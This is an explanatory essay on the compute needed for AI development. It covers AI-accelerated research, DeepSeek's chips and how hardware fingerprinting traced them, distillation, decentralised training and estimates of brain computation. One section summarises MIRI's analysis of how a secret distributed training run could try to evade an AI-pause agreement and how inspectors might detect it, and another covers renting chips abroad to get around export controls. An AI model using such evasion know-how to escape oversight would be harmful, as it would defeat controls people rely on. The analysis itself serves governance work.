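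The best figure Cunningham and colleagues could find is lower, at 9% more productivity per point. It comes from a survey that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which its engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, and the calculation assumes that the engineers gained nothing from the earlier model. At 15% per point, their productivity would have risen about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't strong enough yet but is getting stronger.

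The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents in both surveys were also describing their own tasks, and labour is only part of what research requires. For these reasons, the real figure is lower than 9%.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume, based on a study of pretraining, that the efficiency of methods has tripled each year. They also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which covers all stages of development. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But the threshold would be higher if research effort has grown faster than threefold since laboratories began using AI agents heavily. The calculation helps show which measurements matter, but it can't yet show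 whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

A shortage of chips could also progressively weaken the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. If experiments and capable AI are complements, each further improvement in AI would add less to research on the same hardware. Some methods may be useful only with more training compute than a laboratory has. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in an appendix that researchers may have developed such methods because their companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for methods that suit smaller training runs, and a cut in chips would then slow research less in the long run than the record of the past decade implies.

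### AI researchers run on chips too

AI agents blur the distinction between compute and labour because they need chips to work. In the production function, a laboratory with human researchers keeps all its labour when it loses half its chips. If AI does all the research, losing half the chips halves both inputs, and output falls by half whatever the elasticity. Progress may slow by less than that, because copies of an AI duplicate some of each other's work, but automation should still make research depend more on chips.

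The laboratories' own figures show this dependence growing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model released in July, reports that the share of research compute used to run coding agents internally grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, which can't have started above 1% and may still be small.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detailed figures, which are also self-reported. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its research staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At $2 per H100-hour, $600 a day would rent about 12 H100s continuously. OpenAI's own cost is lower because its prices include a profit. But even half as many chips would be comparable to the eight H100s that were enough for about half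 of the inventions in Barnett's survey.

Running the agents may take less compute than their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, projects that the leading company would use only 5–10% of its compute to run its AI researchers. Their experiments would take 35%, and generating training data another 20%. The forecast is about an imagined company, but it fits the economic argument that a laboratory with plenty of cheap research labour will want more chips for experiments if it needs experiments to make use of that labour.

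Agents can also save compute. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6 independently made several changes that get more output from the chips serving customers. An agent would also save compute by catching a bug before a long run or stopping a hopeless experiment early. But laboratories can use whatever they save to run more experiments, and OpenAI says the number of experiments per researcher running them reached a record in August 2026. Its supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though much of that is for customers.

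More chips may not help if people become the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks, some of which only humans can do, and calculates how much research would be possible with unlimited compute. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the maximum is the amount of research people could do alone, divided by the square of the share of tasks that still need them. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited chips raise research capacity at most fourfold. If it can do 90%, the maximum increase is a hundredfold.

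OpenAI's figures suggest that agents still rely heavily on people. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. Agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as agents remove other constraints.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the restriction mostly changed which models they worked on. Losing chips would have stopped some of the research, because OpenAI already had more experiments waiting than it had chips to run them.

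## How far can developers get without a large data centre?

A developer can get close to the leading models with a few thousand chips if somebody else has already built something similar. The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 chips and released in December 2024. At 1.3 kilowatts each, those chips would draw about 2.7 megawatts, compared with about 210 megawatts for the Grok 4 run in the earlier table. But DeepSeek still needed a data centre, and it had many more chips than it used for that run.

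### What the $5.6 million paid for

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the full training process took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, Nvidia's export version of the H100. Pretraining took 96% of those hours, while post-training took only 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour to get its well-known cost figure of $5.576 million.

V3's reported 2.788 million chip-hours is plausible, though some people doubted that so few could be enough. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training text and predicted about 2.5 million. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the counting rule from the first section gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in the reported time, each chip had to sustain about a third of an H100's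 nominal speed, which is normal. The run used about a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4 and less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

As DeepSeek said at the time, the figure excludes earlier research and all the experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips. V3 gained reasoning skills during post-training from an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 hours almost certainly don't include training that model. At the companies whose budgets Epoch AI examined, final runs took 10% to 23% of research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research compute would have cost $24 million to $56 million at the same rental price.

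In September 2025, DeepSeek published the cost of R1, its first reasoning model, in a supplement to its Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The total was 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The R1-Zero run described earlier took 101,000 of those hours, R1 itself took 41,000, and creating worked examples took 5,000. The total excludes the earlier tests on A100s and the cost of V3, the base model for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that V3 cost about $6 million on top of the $294,000.

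### Which chips does DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted exports. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the two companies also shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the same generation as the H100. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4% of the estimated Hopper total.

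About 10,000 of the 50,000 chips were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s, which compute just as fast. If the rest were H20s, a later export version about a seventh as fast, the total was equal to roughly 24,000 H100s. DeepSeek also had to share the chips with High-Flyer's trading and with the users of its own models. The chip counts are an outside estimate and could be well off, but even half as many chips would make DeepSeek a large company by most researchers' standards.

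Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek hadn't disclosed R1's compute because doing so would show that it had more chips than people thought. The figure DeepSeek later published was only about 5% of V3's, but it doesn't cover failed runs, so their suspicion could still be partly right.

It is less clear which chips trained DeepSeek's next major model, V4, released in April 2026. The United States banned exports to China of two of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 in 2022 and the H800 in 2023, and it also bans Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes the company as stuck with old Hopper chips. Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, had acknowledged a role for its own processors, but that outsiders did not know how the work was split between Huawei and Nvidia chips. In February, an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek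 had used Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

The best public evidence came in November 2026 from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who looked for traces of the hardware in the models. Kasanmascheff explains the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. A graphics chip divides this job among its processing units, so the order of the numbers depends on how many units it has. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost unchanged, such as those for tokens that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of settings for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers.

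He then checked the results on real chips. An H100 reproduced the numbers left in V3, and a Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows he had selected from V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's numbers. The larger V4-Pro also fitted a Blackwell layout, as did models from three other Chinese companies. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

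Financial Express concluded that the Chinese models were trained on Blackwells, but the method only identifies the chip that created the starting numbers, and other chips could have done the training. For every model except V4-Flash, a specially configured AMD chip could also have left the same pattern. Still, starting a large run on one kind of chip and moving it to another would be odd, so training on Blackwells is the most likely explanation.

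DePue estimated that V4-Pro needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. He put some of the clusters behind these models at $200 million to $300 million and each chip at $70,000, which implies roughly 3,000 to 4,000 chips. That is more chips than V3 used, and each one is much faster.

The chips needn't have been in China. In The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), an investor explained that export rules restrict where a company can ship a chip but not who can log in to it. Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia, and a White House adviser said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used some in Thailand. A developer without a large data centre of its own may therefore be using somebody else's. Smuggling is another possible way to get chips.

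### Where DeepSeek's 2026 models stand

DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the leading models. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, puts it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
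| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4-Pro did about as well as the American models on the two public tests and much worse on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so the private scores deserve more weight. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

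V4 took longer than DeepSeek had planned. ChinaTalk cites Chinese press reports that a training run failed in mid-2025 and that moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's caused delays. When the model came out, DeepSeek said it could serve only a limited number of V4-Pro's users because it was short of high-end chips. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its new AI chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk compares to about one week of American production after adjusting for quality.

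Leaders of Chinese laboratories have complained about access to chips for years. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, he has since told investors that training on more Chinese chips is a major priority. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that Alibaba was using most of its compute just to serve customers. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

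These people have reasons to stress the shortage, since it excuses their results and supports their case for more government help or looser export rules. But DeepSeek limited a product it wanted to sell, which is harder to explain as lobbying.

Lee Kai-fu, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, is more positive. In The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*, he estimates that DeepSeek's models may be 10% less capable than the best American ones at 5% to 10% of the cost. It is unclear what "10% less capable" means, and if the cost figure covers only final runs, it has the same problem as the $5.6 million figure.

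### How followers save compute

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were real achievements, and some of their methods were new. But DeepSeek also benefited from coming second, because a follower can save compute in several ways. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1, released a few months earlier, is ten times as much.

Developers can save compute by using published methods, because they don't have to repeat the failed experiments that came before them. Even secret methods spread, because researchers change jobs and talk to each other. For example, Epoch AI mentions people who moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI.

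Knowing that something is possible also helps, even without the details. In 2020, Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but at first gave only an outline of how it worked. Within seven months, a small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, using 64 chips for four weeks. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. It scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

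The largest saving probably comes from training on a stronger model's outputs, usually called distillation. (Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities the stronger model gives to every possible token, which outsiders often can't see.) The developer collects the stronger model's answers, including its reasoning if possible, and trains its own model to imitate them. The compute-intensive search for good answers by trial and error was already done in training the stronger model.

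DeepSeek trained smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, on 800,000 examples of R1's output, or about 4 billion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

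Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter model takes roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in about a week. That is very little compute for a model that came close to R1 in mathematics. But Alibaba had already pretrained the underlying model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as V3. Scores also fall quickly as the models get smaller, so a small developer can't distill all of R1's ability into a model that it could have pretrained itself.

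American companies say that competitors distil their models without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which might come to 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add such data when pretraining V3, but acknowledges that some web pages it collected contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. So a developer can benefit a little from stronger models without trying to.

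Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective across a broad range of tasks, and much more effective for a single narrow skill. But distilled models often do better on tests than on other work. Developers usually still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning, and the leading companies could stop selling access to their best models.

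Some developers skip most of the training by starting from a free model. Gemma-SEA-LION, a Google model adapted for South-East Asian languages, took 1,350 H100-hours to adapt, or about a week on eight chips, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks to add reasoning to a model it had already pretrained. These figures are low for useful models, but they exclude the compute used for pretraining.

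### Catching up is easier than leading

Most of these savings depend on an existing, stronger model, so they can help a developer get closer to the leader but not overtake it. To lead, a developer has to find methods that nobody else has and pay for its own failed experiments.

Leaders also benefit from the methods followers develop to save compute. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy any improvement almost immediately. A method that halves the compute a follower needs does the same for a leader who copies it, so a leader with ten times as many chips keeps that advantage. Even if a follower understands a new method on the first day, it still needs time to train its next model. If that takes three months, the leader has made three more months of progress.

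Epoch AI concludes that a developer probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. However, Epoch AI says the evidence about distillation is thin, and a single large advance like reasoning models could overturn its conclusion.

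Nearly all developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have less compute than the leaders, so the lag of these models is a useful measure of how well followers keep up. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at about three months on average, and its April 2026 essay described it as roughly constant. CAISI's estimate of eight months is longer partly because it compares Chinese models with American ones and uses private tests. On either estimate, an outsider who finds no large data centre can't conclude that a developer is years behind.

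A constant lag also doesn't show that compute is unimportant. The compute used to train the best open models has been growing quickly too, and Epoch AI thinks this is why they have kept up. To see how far better methods go by themselves, we would need a developer whose compute had stayed flat.

### Will small budgets eventually be enough?

Researchers at MIT's FutureTech laboratory argue in "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" that "meek models", which are built on small budgets, will eventually narrow the gap with models built on large ones. Murray describes their simulation in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*. One developer multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year, while the other always spends $1,000. The larger developer's advantage grows for about five years and then shrinks.

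This is because scaling laws have strongly diminishing returns. Suppose both developers start with the same budget and $1,000 buys 4.5 times as much useful compute each year, because chips improve by 50 per cent and methods become three times as efficient. The large developer's useful compute grows by a further factor of 3.6, or about 16-fold a year in total. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers, the losses change as follows, as a percentage of the starting loss above the floor.

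| Year | Small developer | Large developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 27 | 22 |
| 10 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The difference in loss peaks after about five years, as in the MIT simulation, then shrinks because both losses approach the same floor. But the small developer's lag in time keeps growing. After five years, it has reached the loss that the large developer passed 2.3 years earlier, and after ten years it is 4.6 years behind. These growth rates are illustrative, and the MIT researchers may have used different ones.

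The argument depends on two assumptions as well as the mathematics. The first is that a small difference in loss means a small difference in what a model can do. That may be wrong, because a model that predicts text only slightly better might be the first one that can finish a long piece of work without help. The second is that small developers benefit as much from better methods as large developers do. Work from the same laboratory suggests that they don't, since the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule helped large runs far more than small ones.

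The argument is more convincing when applied to fixed levels of capability. If some level is enough to do harm, people with small budgets will eventually reach it, whatever the leaders are doing by then. The MIT researchers therefore think that controls on large computers will work only for a limited time, and that governments should also regulate data, methods and safeguards.

### What universities can still do

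Universities have far fewer chips than companies. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Universities and governments held most of the rest. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Universities have also mostly stopped producing leading models. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from about 60% a year earlier. But the same index found that universities still produced more of the most highly cited papers than companies did. This fits Barnett's finding that many useful methods need few chips. It may also reflect companies' secrecy, since researchers can't cite work that companies haven't published.

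Public money can close some of the gap. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 4,096 chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the run at about 6 million GPU-hours, more than twice V3's total. By the counting rule, it also took nearly twice as many FLOP as V3. Yet Apertus was not among the leading models when it came out in 2025, partly because its developers limited themselves to data they could openly document. Its performance also shows that having a big enough computer doesn't guarantee a leading model.

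### Do the chips have to stand together?

The comparison so far has assumed that a developer's chips are in one place. A group without a data centre might instead be able to combine thousands of small machines in different places, which is called decentralised training.

Slow links make it difficult to train a model without a large data centre, as they did for the Stanford group's gaming cards. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which copies of a model learn from different text and synchronise after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every copy must send about 20 gigabytes per step. A machine with eight modern chips can do that in a fraction of a second over the links inside a data centre. Over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, it would take at least 160 seconds. If a step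 takes ten seconds to compute, the chips would spend 94% of their time waiting.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reduced the waiting with a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps without contacting the others. It then sends only the total change in its parameters since the last synchronisation. The system averages the changes from all the groups, updates a shared model and sends it back. With eight groups, DiLoCo matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, the chips would wait 160 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of work, or 3% of the time.

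The copies diverge between synchronisations, so the method tends to work less well with more groups or longer gaps. The original experiments also used small models, with at most 400 million parameters, though later runs over the internet have been much larger.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times smaller |
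| Covenant-72B (Templar, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 1,000 times smaller |

About 150 H100s in one building could do the larger run in ninety days. That run used about a seventh of V3's compute. These projects show that large models can be trained over ordinary internet connections, but nobody has yet trained a leading model this way.

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that continued while the largest ordinary runs grew fivefold a year, decentralised runs would close a thousandfold gap in about five years. But they started from almost nothing, which made fast growth easier. Another thousandfold increase would take far more than volunteers, because somebody would have to supply and pay for as many chips as a leading company uses.

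Consumer hardware makes this harder. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's speed, so matching the Grok 4 run in ninety days would take about a million cards at data-centre efficiency, and more in practice because they would be used less efficiently. Training normally takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a card with 24 gigabytes can hold a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. A model the size of Covenant-72B would have to be split across about 50 cards, which would have to exchange intermediate results during every step. DiLoCo doesn't remove that traffic, because it only reduces communication between complete copies of the model.

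Large companies are in a better position because they can link a few big sites with fast private cables. Microsoft says it is building several sites with hundreds of thousands of chips each and intends to train models across regions. Each of these sites would still be a very large data centre.

Lockwood, who used to build giant clusters at Microsoft and now works for a data-storage company, thinks they are no longer essential. He says that OpenAI's largest model was a disappointment and that its first reasoning model probably came from a smaller and older machine. He infers this partly from what OpenAI and Microsoft didn't announce, which is weak evidence. He also notes that developers like big clusters because they can finish a run in three days instead of a month, which is a good reason to keep building them even if developers willing to wait could manage with less.

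### Could a scattered run stay secret?

People who want an international agreement to pause AI development worry about decentralised training, because inspectors might watch the large data centres and miss thousands of small ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed such an agreement, under which countries would register all but the smallest groups of AI chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the first version of the agreement didn't deal with this problem well enough. It proposes a stricter definition of which groups of chips countries must register, which would make a secret training run much larger and more expensive.

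MIRI concludes that such a run would be very unlikely to stay secret. Countries would count most of the existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few unaccounted for. The organisers would need tens of thousands of sites and people to maintain them, any of whom could report the operation in return for protection and a reward. Inspectors who found one site might be able to trace others.

The argument about people is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on any particular technology. The estimates of size and cost are less certain, because they come from a simulation that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and better methods could reduce the number of sites. MIRI also assumes that the major powers have signed the agreement and counted their chips. No such count exists at present, and the groups that run decentralised training have no reason to hide, since they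 advertise their runs to attract more chips.

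## Could human-level AI be developed on a small computer?

DeepSeek and the other developers who managed with fewer chips all used methods close to those behind the leading models. Some researchers think that a very different method could reach human-level AI without a data centre. The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on a limited amount of computation, and they argue that a few modern chips can already perform that much. In their view, only the right algorithm is missing, and a small group could find it.

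The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't require a large amount of power. But estimates of how much computing the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how hard it would be to find an algorithm for general intelligence.

### How much computation does a brain do?

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, looked for a speed at which a computer with the right software could do anything a brain can do. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. He compared this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying one existing bridge. That can show how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

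Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of the signals between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between these cells, and he thought each one most plausibly carries a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. He then allowed between 1 and 100 operations for the effect of each signal:

**10^13 to 10^15 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s**

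He thought this range would also cover the brain changes that make up learning, though he was less sure of that. He left out slower and less precise kinds of chemical signalling because he didn't expect them to add much.

He compared the result with three other methods:

- Scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate. An old estimate for the retina, the light-sensitive tissue in the eye, implies 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain. More recent neural network models of the retina imply 10^16 to 10^20. Image-recognition networks, compared with the part of the brain that handles vision, imply 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.
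- Physical limits. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so even an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do only about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations per second.
- Communication. One rough comparison of how fast brains and chips move information suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and another suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The nominal speed of one H100 is 10^15 FLOP/s.

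The range could be too low if details he left out matter. For example, one group trained a neural network to imitate a single nerve cell closely, and a brain's worth of such networks might need about 10^21 FLOP/s. The usual reply is that copying a machine's parts takes far more computing than doing the machine's job. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) mentions a program that simulates every transistor in very old video games. In 2011, the fastest computers still couldn't run Pong that way at full speed, though any cheap computer can play Pong.

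Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, used this reasoning to argue for a lower figure. He took the lower synapse count, allowed one operation per signal, and thought writing the brain's algorithm directly for a chip could reduce the computation by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. He settled on 10^14 FLOP/s as a cautious upper limit and gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. This estimate assumes that people have already known how to build such an AI for about three years and have made it more efficient.

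The gaming PC has two technical problems. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that its graphics card reaches its rated speed only on large, regular blocks of multiplication, while signals in the brain are scattered. The other problem is memory. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he said he was more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes kept his 75%, but he reports that another writer, Jacob Cannell, thinks memory alone would raise the training requirement to about 1,000 GPUs.

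### From running a mind to raising one

Carlsmith's figure is for running a finished mind, and he stressed that creating one could be far harder. A simple way to estimate training compute is to imagine a computer that learns as a person does, over about 30 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 30 years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds) is roughly 10^24 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for other brain estimates, assuming 40% utilisation throughout.

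| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | H100s to run it | FLOP for 30 years of learning | H100s to do that in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's main range) | 0.03 | 10^22 | 3 |
| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper limit) | 0.3 | 10^23 | 32 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 3 | 10^24 | 320 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 250 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith thinks more is unlikely) | 2.5 million | 10^30 | 320 million |

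At the central figure, the 320 chips would draw about 420 kilowatts and cost about $1.4 million to rent at $2 per chip per hour. In the bottom row, training would take about sixteen times as many chips as the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

Developers passed the central figure years ago. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute, GPT-4 about 20 times and Grok 4 about 500 times, but none matched skilled people across most intellectual work. This may be because the brain does more computation than Carlsmith estimated, because today's training methods are much less efficient than a child's learning, or because a child is born with a great deal that a new network lacks.

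The most serious objection to the lifetime estimate is that evolution had already done most of the search. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated how much computation developers would need if they had to repeat that search. She counted the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors' populations since the first animals with nerve cells, which comes to about 10^41 FLOP. That is 10^17 times the lifetime estimate and more than any conceivable data centre could perform.

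Researchers wouldn't have to repeat evolution in full. Evolution searched blindly, and mostly for traits other than intelligence, while researchers can study brains and build on existing programs. But the gap between 10^24 and 10^41 is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from the brain about how much computing it takes to discover an algorithm for human-level AI.

Byrnes thinks programmers would have to rediscover little of what evolution found, and he expects that a small team could work out the brain's inherited settings by trial and error. This is partly because the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. That limits the length of the description, but a short description can still be very hard to find. Trial and error also takes compute. If every serious attempt required 10^24 FLOP, a group with 320 H100s could make only four attempts a year. It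 would have to learn most of what it needed from much smaller tests, whose results can be misleading.

Byrnes has also pointed out that the ratio of training compute to running compute may be very different in brains and in language models. Raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of adult work. For language models, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the corresponding factor at perhaps several hundred million. If brain-like AI kept the brain's ratio, almost anyone who could run it could also train it. Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, has suggested that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and that people learn for less only because they die. If so, the short human childhood may not be a sign of an especially efficient algorithm. Byrnes thinks this explains only part of the difference.

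*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay from June 2026, also questions whether human learning is so efficient. It argues that a teenager has spent nearly two decades learning about the world before learning to drive, which is left out when people compare the teenager's 30 hours of practice with the enormous amounts of data self-driving cars need. Byrnes agreed in the discussion but said his argument rests instead on people's ability to do things no existing AI can.

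### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the small project

The idea that a small project could suddenly build powerful AI is older than today's language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute now called MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it online in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would eventually become good enough at AI research to improve itself, with each improvement helping it find the next. One project could then go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. Hanson thought progress would come from many separate innovations that spread through the economy, so no small group would get far ahead. He expected the major change to come when people learned to copy human brains into software.

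Yudkowsky expected so much from software because he considers human brains, and human institutions even more so, very inefficient. In a later exchange that Byrnes quotes, he said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually get "AGI on a home computer from 1995", but added that getting fairly close might take a hundred years or a thousand. His claim is about the ultimate limit of good software, and doesn't imply that the first AGI will run on a home computer.

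Critics of Yudkowsky doubt that software has so much room to improve. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* argues that brains are already nearly as efficient as possible, and that intelligence requires predictable amounts of compute. A reader replied that this would also seem to rule out the large jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans. But a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so at least some of that jump may have come from more compute.

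So far, events have not closely matched either Hanson's or Yudkowsky's view. Nobody has copied a human brain into software, and the most capable AI has come from large companies spending billions on chips. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than his position in the debate with Hanson implied. The debate remains unsettled because it was about what happens once AI can do AI research better than people can.

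### Would the software arrive before or after the hardware?

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a popular argument that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060, because computers as powerful as the brain would become cheap within a few decades and researchers would probably write the software within two decades after that. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the software took longer than the hardware.

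They concluded that the later human-level AI arrives, the more sudden its effects are likely to be. Anders Sandberg summarised this in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), writing that an early arrival would probably be slower and more predictable. If the software is ready before the hardware is cheap, the first human-level AI needs one of the biggest computers in the world and its owners can run only a few copies, whereas if the hardware has been cheap for years, they can run many copies as soon as the software is ready.

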